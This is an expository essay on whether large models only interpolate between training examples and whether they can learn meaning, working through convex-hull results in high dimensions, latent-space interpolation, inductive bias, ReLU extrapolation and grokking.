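# Do large models learn meaning, and do they only interpolate? Two arguments about machine learning and problem-solving

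## What large models learn from, and the two arguments about them

A large model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, take in and produce text and computer code, and many current systems also handle images and video. An automatic procedure sets a model's numbers using a collection of examples called the training corpus, which consists of web pages, books, articles, photographs, film and software. People made or selected nearly all of this material, and they made most of it to represent something else, as a weather report describes the weather or a photograph shows a bridge.

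Two criticisms of large models start from how the models are trained. One is that a system built by fitting examples can only interpolate between them, so it does not solve problems that are really new. The other is that a system trained only on representations has no evident way to learn what they represent. Critics often conflate the two.

### How developers make a large model

A program first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Dutch city of Leiden, in which common words like "beautiful" stay whole while the rarer "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". The network then learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model given "To be or not to"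 might assign the highest probability to "be". To write text, the model predicts a token, appends it, and repeats with the longer sequence.

The simplest version of this counts words instead of using a network. Suppose the whole corpus is the three sentences "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". The word "the" occurs three times, and "cat" follows it twice, so the estimated probability of "cat" after "the" is 2/3, and of "dog" 1/3. After "cat", "sat" and "ran" get 1/2 each. After "dog", "ran" gets zero, because "dog ran" never appears in the corpus. An old remedy is to add one to every count. With five words in the vocabulary, "ran" after "dog" then gets (0 + 1)/(1 + 5), or 1/6. But "cat" after "dog" also gets 1/6, so the remedy allows new sentences without distinguishing sensible ones from nonsense.

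Neural networks improve on this by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that appear near the same words end up with similar vectors. For example, "coffee" and "tea" have similar vectors because both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew". In the toy corpus, "cat" and "dog" both follow "the" and precede "sat", so a network would tend to give them similar vectors, and some of the probability that "ran" has after "cat" would carry over to "dog". In a transformer, the usual design for language models, successive layers also revise each token's vector using information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" takes in information from the vector for "class".

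The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that came next and computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next word after "the" is "dog" and the model gave it a probability of 1/3, the loss is about 1.1; at 2/3, the loss would be about 0.4. The procedure then slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process for the rest of the corpus. The result is a single function from token sequences to probabilities. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a literal example of a network as a function. He trained a network with 697 adjustable numbers on 262,144 sample points describing a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network's version had the right overall shape, but it consisted of many small flat pieces joined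 at their edges.

A low loss on the training data does not show that a model will do well on new data, since memorizing the examples would also achieve it. Developers therefore test the model on data held back from training. A model that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental features of the training sample. Test data are in distribution if they come from the same process as the training data, and out of distribution if they come from a different one. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A photograph of a camel on a lawn would be out of distribution for a model trained on that collection. When a corpus has trillions of words, it is often hard to tell whether a question is in or out of distribution. The corpus may also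 already contain the test question or its answer, a problem called contamination.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in its corpus, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Many recent models are then trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a numerical reward and adjusts. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the method does not need a dataset of correct responses. It needs only a way to score outcomes, and it is usually easier to recognise a good output than to produce one.

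For a language model, convenient tasks are those whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. If the task is to calculate 17 × 24, the model writes several attempts, a checker compares the last line of each with 408, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model also has to try some unlikely moves, because repeating only what has already earned a reward can leave it stuck with a mediocre method.

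This last stage gives the model feedback that the corpus does not contain. The model produces its own attempts, so no earlier text records whether they succeed. Running a program can show that it fails its tests, even if nobody has described that failure before. People still influence this stage because they choose the tasks and write the checkers, and the attempts start from what the network learned in pretraining. But the reward is a different sort of information from another page of text. Van Duijn and colleagues add that developers have a practical motive for getting data this way, because they have already used almost the entire internet for pretraining.

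### The interpolation argument

The criticism about filling in between examples has four steps:

1. A learned system is a function fitted to examples.
2. Such a function is reliable only between its examples or near them.
3. A new problem needs an answer that is neither between the examples nor near them.
4. So a learned system does not solve new problems.

"Solve" has to mean "solve reliably" here, because step 2 is about reliability and allows for a lucky success. In the exact geometrical sense, a point is "between" the examples if it lies inside their convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages). Millière and Buckner use a looser sense, in which a system interpolates when the training distribution supports the relevant region well, so that the new case is similar enough to the old ones "under an appropriate notion of similarity". Whether a case counts as interpolation then depends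 heavily on which notion of similarity is appropriate. Two multiplications can differ in every digit and call for the same procedure, while changing one word in a riddle can change the right answer.

People who make this argument point out that models that handle advanced mathematics have failed on small variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They take such failures to show that the models' success depended on familiar wording.

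The interpolation argument is more careful than the charge that models simply recite. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not like that, because they produce text that is absent from their corpus and can memorise only a limited amount. But a system that interpolates also produces new text, so this point does not refute the interpolation argument. The argument also differs from the inference that models do nothing except predict tokens because they learn by predicting the next token. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". It wrongly treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out the later stages of training.

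The complaint that neural networks merely fit curves goes back at least to 1992. Xu and colleagues credit Haley and Soloway, along with Barnard and Wessels, with early evidence that simple networks fail to extrapolate even simple polynomials. Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, drew a mild conclusion. They blamed a network's odd behaviour in a diagnosis task on a mismatch between task and technique, since some applications need only interpolation and others need extrapolation too. The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the point into an argument about the mind. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, described inputs as lists of yes-or-no features and defined a "training space" containing every input whose feature values had all appeared in training. Generalising inside that space is, informally, interpolation, and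 generalising outside it is extrapolation. In one example, the learner sees fifteen five-digit binary numbers, all ending in 0, each paired with itself. When Marcus informally asked people about 11111, they consistently answered 11111. He argued that the popular networks of the time could not learn to do this because the last digit had never been 1 in training. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, made the same charge against the much larger networks that had since appeared. He argued that they needed a great deal of data, and test cases similar enough for answers to be "interpolated in between old ones". He counted François Chollet, a Google researcher, among the other doubters. On Freeborn's account, Chollet refined the charge in 2019 by suggesting that the relevant interpolation often takes place along a latent manifold, a lower-dimensional surface on which natural data lie, rather than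 among the raw inputs.

### The meaning argument

The criticism about representations is shorter:

1. The training corpus holds representations, not the things represented.
2. No tested theory says that fitting representations yields what they mean.
3. So the claim that models grasp meaning is unsupported.

The conclusion is about the state of the evidence, so someone could accept it and still think it quite possible that models grasp meaning. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended a stronger claim, that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning at all. They argued for it with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable. Both versions draw on an older worry, the "grounding problem" that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. A dictionary explains words with other words, so a reader who starts with none of them can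 only go from one unknown word to another and never reaches the things they stand for.

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Miracchi Titus describes how developers build systems like ChatGPT with a "statistics-of-occurrence" strategy, in which a network uses information about which words and phrases occur together to behave much as a person might. As Millière and Buckner report her view, sensitivity to those statistics explains the behaviour better than a genuine grasp of meaning does.

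Step 2 allows that researchers have theories. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five positions that researchers have defended, out of sixteen that are logically possible. They differ over whether plain language models have semantics or only chatbots trained on feedback do, whether that semantics consists in links between expressions or in reference to the world, and what secures the reference. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a model's internal states and outputs can mean something beyond the interpretations that people put on them. Step 2 therefore depends on whether such theories have been tested, and on what a test would look like.

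Step 1 describes the corpus, and therefore pretraining. The argument leaves open whether a checker's verdict on a failed program is another representation or some contact with the thing itself. "Grasp meaning" is also imprecise. Freeborn separates the question of whether a model understands human language from the question of whether understanding language gives it any wider understanding of the world. Debates about language models tend to blur the two.

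### The premise that joins them

Neither the interpolation argument nor the meaning argument entails the other, because the first is only about novelty and the second is only about meaning. Ordinary cases show how one conclusion could be true and the other false. A pupil may understand what a prime number is but be unable to prove anything about primes that the class has not covered. A pocket calculator will correctly multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, though few people would say that it understands what numbers are.

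A critic who doubts that models grasp meaning can extend that doubt to problem-solving only by adding the premise that solving a problem requires grasping what it is about. With this premise, it follows that the claim that models solve problems is unsupported. It does not follow that models fail to solve problems, because the meaning argument establishes only that nobody has shown that models grasp meaning, not that they lack it.

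The linking premise also implies that a model that has solved a problem, for example by proving an open conjecture, grasps what the problem is about. A critic who relies on this premise therefore cannot accept the solution and dispute only the understanding.

The interpolation argument would need a different premise to reach a conclusion about meaning, that whoever grasps a subject can solve new problems in it. The pupil is a counterexample. Freeborn gives a weaker version to explain why extrapolation appeals to people as a diagnostic: a system with deeper understanding should *sometimes* succeed beyond its training data, while one that has learned only local fits will often fail there. He therefore treats the dispute over interpolation as a "proxy battle" in a larger one about understanding.

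What the linking premise requires depends on what "grasping" involves. Freeborn's own definition of understanding is deliberately undemanding and does not require awareness. A system understands some property of a thing if it contains an internal model that tracks the property without merely memorising it, if stable principles connect the model's terms to the thing, and if the system can use the model to derive the property at least approximately. By that standard, even the calculator might grasp something about arithmetic, in which case it would not be a counterexample to the premise. Other philosophers require much more. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian's condition that a thinker who draws an inference must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If grasping a problem requires something like this, the calculator grasps nothing, and anyone who accepts the linking premise must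 also deny that it solves multiplication problems.

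## Interpolation and extrapolation as positions relative to the data

The interpolation argument depends on its second step, that a fitted function is reliable only between its examples or near them. Many researchers treat something like this as a fact. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) says, "Interpolation is easy, extrapolation is hard", and recommends collecting enough data to turn a problem into an interpolation. Whether the step is true depends on what "between" means. Under the usual geometrical definition, it is false for image classifiers, because nearly every image they classify correctly lies outside the region that counts as between. The step is more plausible with "near" instead of "between", at least for small networks, but whether it is true can then depend on how nearness is measured.

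### Weighted averages and the convex hull

To tell whether a new case lies between old ones, we first have to describe every case by the same set of measurements. A patient might be described by age and blood pressure, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels by its 784 brightness values. Each value is a coordinate, and the number of coordinates is the dimension, d.

A convex combination of the points x₁, …, xₙ is a weighted average of them, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The convex hull of the points is the set of all such averages. For three examples at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull is the triangle with those corners. The point (1, 1) is inside it, because it equals ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4). The point (3, 3) is outside, because it would need a weight of −½ on the first example and ¾ on each of the other two.

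Predicting at (1, 1) is geometric interpolation and predicting at (3, 3) is extrapolation, even though 3 is within the range the examples cover on each coordinate. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) mentions a more obvious case, a patient older than everyone in the training set. The point (3, 3) is more like a patient whose age and blood pressure are each ordinary, but in a combination that no blend of earlier patients matches.

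A test photograph can come from the same process as the training photographs and still lie outside their hull, so being in distribution is different from being inside the hull. Some fields nevertheless treat the two as equivalent. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) presents the hull as a way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution samples, but acknowledges that this method labels most points as out-of-distribution when there are many dimensions.

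Machine-learning researchers also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data with zero error, regardless of where new points lie. A model that does this is in the interpolation regime. A curve that passes through all of twenty noisy measurements is in that regime and a straight line through the middle of them is not, but either can be used to predict between the measurements or beyond them. Deep networks often fit noisy data exactly and still generalise well, as Mitra (2021) points out in *Fitting Elephants*, although textbooks used to warn that such a fit would ruin a model's predictions. Freeborn describes an influential 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks flexible enough to fit random labels perfectly still did well on new data when the training labels were real. Pretraining a language model does not normally reach zero error. In the three-sentence corpus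 about the cat and the dog, "sat" and "ran" each follow "cat" once, so no assignment of probabilities removes the loss on both.

### Why new points fall outside in high dimensions

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) disputed the idea that neural networks succeed by interpolating. Using the hull definition, they argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies inside the hull of any training set of realistic size. According to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, LeCun considers it specious to say that neural networks interpolate, because in high dimensions everything is extrapolation.

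Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). Suppose that the training examples and the new example all come uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the probability that the new example is inside the hull tends to 1 as d grows if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training examples, and to 0 if there are fewer. The threshold is about 51 examples for d = 20, 18 million for d = 60, and 11 trillion for d = 100. These numbers are not practical counts. The theorem describes a limit as d grows without bound, so it guarantees nothing at d = 20, and real data do not fill a ball uniformly.

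The threshold is also far too low for this purpose, because Bárány and Füredi's theorem is about a different event, that at least one of the n points lies inside the hull of the others. A short argument bounds the chance that a single new point lies inside the hull of the training points. Take a ball of radius 1 centred on the origin. For each training point, draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to that point. For any point z outside all the smaller balls, consider the flat boundary through z at right angles to the line from the origin to z. Every training point lies on the origin's side of this boundary, so no weighted average of them can equal z. The smaller balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the radius of the big ball, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume, so the hull fills at most n/2^d of the big ball.

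With 51 examples in 20 dimensions, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull is thus at most about 1 in 20,000. The figure 2^(d/2) comes from the same bound. Each of n points has a chance of at most roughly n/2^d of being inside the hull of the rest, and these n chances add up to one when n is 2^(d/2). For a new point to be inside almost surely, the training set has to be much larger. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) shows that the hull tends to fill the whole volume of a ball only if the number of points grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. The error about the threshold therefore does not weaken Balestriero and colleagues' argument, since the correct figure makes interpolation even rarer.

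The shape of the data makes a big difference, though. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved that, as d grows, somewhat more than 1.213^d random corners of a d-dimensional cube are enough for their convex hull to fill nearly all of the cube. At d = 100, 1.213^d is about 240 million, a feasible size for a data set.

### What happened with images

Because image data do not form a ball or a cube, Balestriero and colleagues also measured what share of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and took increasingly large patches from the centre of each image, starting with a few pixels. The share inside the hull fell exponentially as they added pixels and was negligible long before they reached whole images.

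A defender of interpolation would reply that networks classify features they compute from the pixels, not the raw pixels themselves. So the researchers ran the images through ResNet-18, a network already trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers. They tested random selections of 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

| Data set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
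|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Training the network did not bring the test images inside the hull. On ImageNet with 20 features, 30% of them were inside with an untrained ResNet-18, and 48% with a random linear mapping. The middle column is also a check on the figure of 51 examples for 20 dimensions. Each training set had at least 50,000 images, yet between 48% and 79% of the test images were outside the hull.

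Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of its training set, even when images were represented by the 64 numbers that a trained network computed shortly before its decision. But the distances were moderate. In pixel space, the most remote CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart and the hull is 13,621 units across. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguished moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from the extrapolation a shoe classifier would need to find tumours in liver scans.

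These experiments are old and their networks were small by current standards, but they show that a fitted function does not fail simply because a point lies outside the hull. Performance may still drop there. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, tested three standard classifiers, none of them a deep network, on 109 data sets and scored them separately inside and outside the hull. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best of the three averaged 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, and the one with the widest gap averaged 0.85 and 0.76. These drops are real but moderate, and some of the difference may come from differences between the data sets. They also noted that hull membership could mislead in both directions, since a point inside may be in an empty region while a point just outside may have close neighbours.

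### The reply from latent space

François Chollet's version of the interpolation argument rests on the manifold hypothesis rather than on the hull of the pixels. The hypothesis is that natural data occupy a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of possible inputs. The current edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, illustrates this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values, so there are 256^784 possible images, and hardly any of them look like digits. Those that do are connected, so you can gradually deform one digit into another through images that nearly all still look like digits. Moving along such a path is interpolation on the manifold, whereas averaging two digits pixel by pixel is interpolation in the raw coordinates and usually doesn't produce a digit. Describing positions on the manifold takes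 fewer coordinates than the raw inputs have, and the space of those coordinates is an example of a latent space.

On this view, networks are capable of "local generalization", which Chollet explained in a 2017 Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*, as coping with new inputs only if they stay very close to the training data. Chollet contrasted this with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can use an abstract model of a situation to handle something they have never met. The same post said that programming was out of reach for deep learning however much data one supplied, and that no such model could read a description of a software product and produce the code. Models now do this routinely. A defender of the view could answer that today's successes are also local, but in a much richer latent space. The textbook still says to expect no more than "crude interpolation between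 its training samples".

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the manifold reply. They generated artificial data along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and found that the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. This result is correct about the hull in the surrounding space, but a believer in the manifold hypothesis wants to know about positions along the curve.

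Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for the latent coordinates. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last layer before the decision, and then trained an autoencoder on the activity of those units. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. Here the middle layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. To check whether the compression had lost anything important, he put the reconstructed activity back into the original network and measured its accuracy. Eight units, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the accuracy. In those coordinates, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks also had fewer underlying dimensions.

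With 16 coordinates, about half of the test images lay inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example as predictors of error. Distance predicted error better. The network tended to misclassify images that were far from every training example, even if they were inside the hull, and to classify images correctly if they were close to one, even if they were outside it. Hull membership added little predictive value that was consistent across networks and data sets.

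The low dimension is harder to interpret. The layer comes just before a choice among ten classes, so it needs to preserve little beyond what separates them. A few coordinates may describe that choice well without describing the variety of the images, and we cannot assume that a few would also be enough for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. This concern applies less to the result about distance, because that result also held among the original 128 numbers.

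### Why both results can hold

An affine map stretches, rotates, shears or shifts a space without bending it. It sends x to Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector. It preserves weighted averages because the weights add up to 1, so A(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + b equals w₁(Ax₁ + b) + w₂(Ax₂ + b), and the same holds for any number of points. A point inside the hull of the data therefore stays inside the hull when the point and the data are both mapped. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, cannot turn an interpolation into an extrapolation.

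Dropping coordinates is also an affine map, but it cannot be reversed, and it can move points from outside to inside, as when a bird above a field casts its shadow within the field. This is why the shares in the table are highest with the fewest features.

A map that bends the space can move a new point from inside the convex hull of the training examples to outside it. Suppose the training examples are at 0° and 90° on a circle of radius 1, and the new point is at 45°. If the only coordinate is the angle θ, the new point is inside the hull because 45 is between 0 and 90. If the coordinates are instead the positions in the plane, (cos θ, sin θ), the examples become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight segment between them, with its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). The new point is at about (0.71, 0.71), which is outside the hull.

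Adding more examples does not bring a new point on the circle inside their convex hull. A straight line between two points of a circle runs inside the circle, so no point on the circle is a weighted average of others. But more examples do shrink the gap. On a circle of radius 1, a new point between examples 90° apart is at most 0.29 from the hull, and a new point between examples 1° apart is at most 0.00004 away. A function that changes smoothly around the circle would be easy to estimate at that second point, although doing so is technically extrapolation.

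Using the angle also has a problem. If the examples are at 10° and 350°, the hull of the angles runs from 10° to 350°. It contains 180°, on the far side of the circle, but leaves out 0°, which is midway between the examples along the shorter arc. In plane coordinates, if there are examples all around the circle, the hull contains the centre, even though the centre is not on the circle and is a full radius away from every example. The centre is analogous to the pixel average of two digits, which is inside the hull of the images but is not a digit.

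So the two papers do not disagree about the facts. Balestriero and colleagues computed hulls from pixels and from a network's features without transforming them, while Bonnasse-Gahot computed them after a nonlinear map had flattened the activity. Freeborn similarly concludes that most predictions of deep networks are probably extrapolations relative to the hull and close to interpolations on the manifold.

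### Language models

With text, the distinction depends even more on the choice of coordinates. If we write 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and 0 for "sat" and 1 for "ran", the three training sentences in the earlier cat-and-dog corpus are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The unseen sentence "the dog ran" is (1, 1), which is outside the triangle they form. More generally, if the coordinates are yes-or-no features, such as whether the third word is "ran", every text is a corner of a cube. No corner is a weighted average of other corners, because a coordinate can average exactly 0 or 1 only if all the points in the average agree on it. By this standard, every new sentence is an extrapolation, however trivial the change.

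By Gary Marcus's "training space" standard, "the dog ran" is instead interpolation, because every feature value in it has appeared in training. His example of 11111, after training on numbers that all end in 0, is outside the training region by both standards. Because the last digit never varies in the training examples, 11111 is also what the philosopher Toby Ord calls hyperpolation.

A language model represents words as vectors. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes a test of six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, with inputs on the line between two words' vectors. Each input is a weighted average of two familiar vectors, but appears in no text. If the models simply interpolated, the probability of an output should move from its value for one word to its value for the other as the input moves along the line. In about 20% of cases, the probability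 departed from this pattern by more than a simple interpolation model could explain, so an input can lie between two others without its output being a blend of theirs.

Researchers have also counted hull membership inside language models, using the hull of the vectors that a layer combines. In a transformer, each attention head normally produces a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, so its output stays within their hull. *MANAR* (2026) describes a memory component added to pretrained models for text, images and speech. With this component, often more than half of a layer's outputs fell outside the hull of the vectors that went into them. This result describes how the layer combines its inputs, but it does not show where a prompt lies relative to the training corpus.

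*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies the idea of the training set's hull to language models, but only verbally. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many new inputs fall inside the hull of a large model's corpus, and such a count might not be very informative. The internal vectors of these models have thousands of coordinates. Even with 10 trillion examples spread uniformly through a ball of only 100 dimensions, the bound n/2^d puts the chance that a new point falls inside the hull below 1 in 10^17. Real vectors are not spread uniformly, but the result would probably depend mainly on how many coordinates the researcher kept.

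*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses distance instead. Its "extrapolation uncertainty" is the worst performance that a perfectly trained model of a given type could have on any text within a distance δ of the training texts. It is zero at δ = 0 and never decreases as δ grows. This definition fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that nearness matters more than the hull, but it requires a measure of distance between texts. Counting changed words would be a poor measure because a single word can matter so much in a riddle.

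### What is left of the second step

The second step of the interpolation argument is false if "between" means inside the hull of the raw inputs, because image classifiers are reliable on a great many points outside it. Using the hull in latent coordinates does not fix the problem, since Bonnasse-Gahot found that hull membership there was a poor guide to a network's errors. The step is better stated in terms of "near", with nearness measured in coordinates that the network has learned. Evidence from small classifiers supports that version.

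But the third step, that a new problem needs an answer neither between the examples nor near them, then has to use the same coordinates. A critic can easily switch coordinates without noticing, for example by explaining a model's success on an unseen multiplication by its closeness to familiar ones in latent space, and then calling a research problem new because nobody has written about it. The first judgement uses the model's coordinates, and the second uses something like the wording or the subject matter. An unsolved problem could be far from everything in the corpus in wording but near solved problems in coordinates that capture the method. The third step is then false for that problem, and the argument gives no reason to expect the model to fail on it.

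The claim can also become true by definition if someone picks the coordinates after seeing which answers were right, because they can then place every success near the data and every failure far away. Bonnasse-Gahot avoided this by training the autoencoder only to rebuild the network's activity on training images, with no information about which test images the network would get wrong. Distance from the data could therefore have turned out to be unrelated to the errors. A claim that language models only interpolate needs coordinates chosen before anyone sees which answers are right.

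Even with the right coordinates, a new point's position relative to the data does not determine what a fitted function will do there. Suppose the training examples are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), where the second number is the output. The functions y = x and y = |x| both fit these examples perfectly and agree everywhere between them. At x = −1, y = x gives −1 and y = |x| gives 1. Both functions are extrapolating at that point, but if the true rule is y = x, only the first is correct.

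## What settles a prediction beyond the data

Functions that fit the same examples can differ between those examples as well as beyond them. For any number c, y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), because the product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 2.5 the product is −0.375, so the prediction is 2.5 if c is 0 and −0.5 if c is 8, and other choices of c can give any other value.

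So infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, and the examples alone never determine the answer at a new point. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A learning system has to prefer some of the fitting functions to others, and whatever produces that preference is its inductive bias. Most people would answer 2.5 here because they favour straight lines.

Predictions between examples and predictions beyond them both depend on a bias, although only the first kind is safe according to the interpolation argument. The two differ because many reasonable biases, such as a preference for smooth functions, give nearly the same answer between close examples but very different answers far from them.

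### No bias suits every problem

Suppose inputs have three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and a system has seen the correct yes-or-no answer for seven of them. Two functions fit those answers, one giving "yes" for the eighth input and the other giving "no". If both are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time. The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this by showing that no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible functions. Yet animals and machines often learn well, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out. Real problems are therefore not a random draw from all possible functions, and a method works when its bias suits the problems it meets. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that this also applies to deep networks.

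*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard biases from soft ones. A hard bias rules out some functions, as when a model can represent only straight lines, while a soft bias leaves all of them available but favours some. Weight decay, a common soft bias, slightly shrinks the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) at every training step, so training tends to favour solutions that work with small weights over those that need large ones.

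Researchers often describe neural networks as biased towards simple functions. Even if they are, that bias is not neutral. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so choosing a language is part of choosing the bias. For example, a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin is x² + y² = 1 in ordinary coordinates but r = 1 in polar coordinates. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks for which the usual networks' preference for simple functions is not the best bias.

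### Straight lines outside the training range

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is flat and then slopes in a straight line, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces. The number of pieces is finite, so if the input keeps moving in one direction, the network's output eventually follows a straight line.

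Xu and colleagues found that networks' predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. When they fitted straight lines to predictions outside the data, R² was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also proved that, for two-layer networks under idealised conditions, including infinite width, the network's slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin.

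A network trained on examples of y = x² between x = −1 and x = 1 may fit the curve almost perfectly in that range and still be wrong outside it. At x = 1, the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network keeps that slope beyond x = 1, it predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. At x = 10, it predicts 19 instead of 100.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Two-layer networks with quadratic units could extrapolate a quadratic function, but four-layer ones could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

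Changing the coordinates can also make the straight line correct. Suppose we train a network to predict log y from log x, where y = x² and the training values of x lie between 0.5 and 2. Since log(x²) = 2 log x, the function to learn is now a straight line. Extending it to x = 3 gives 2 log 3 = log 9, which is correct.

Xu and colleagues similarly varied the design of the network. One can find the shortest distance to a junction by adding each neighbouring junction's own shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, then taking the smallest total. A network with the minimum built in only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Such networks extrapolated well to unfamiliar graphs, while networks that summed over the neighbours did not. The choice made much less difference inside the training range, so good performance there is weak evidence that a network has a suitable bias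 for problems outside it.

### Why universal approximation does not help

*The Extrapolation Problem*, an online essay, argues that today's networks cannot extrapolate at all. One commenter replied that neural networks are universal function approximators, so a large enough one could approximate whatever function extrapolates correctly.

The theorem behind this reply guarantees that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin throughout the region, as long as its units do not compute a polynomial. Some network will therefore closely match x² from −10 to 10, a region that includes x = 3. But the theorem also guarantees networks that closely match x² between −1 and 1 and then continue in a straight line or drop to zero. All of these networks fit examples from between −1 and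 1, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce the right one. Another commenter made the same objection, that the theorem has to hold for every function while extrapolation means picking one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They correctly note that the theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. The theorem is also restricted to bounded regions and leaves open what a trained network does outside them, so it supports neither the sceptics nor their opponents on that question. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) is therefore wrong to infer from this restriction that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data".

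Results for unbounded regions do not change this, because they are still about which networks exist. A finite ReLU network becomes a straight line far from the origin, and x² outgrows any straight line, so no such network stays within a fixed distance of x² everywhere. *Universal Function Approximation on Graphs* (2020) uses polynomials to prove a more general version. Networks can approximate functions that fade to zero far from the origin, according to *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023). *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* (Neufeld and Schmocker, 2024) covers more functions with other measures of error, some of which give less weight to errors far from the origin.

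### A network that finds an exact rule

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for such operations, mostly modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Each network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest.

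When trained on half of the division table, the network got almost all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It had little success on the other entries until about 100,000 steps, and took about a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed success "grokking".

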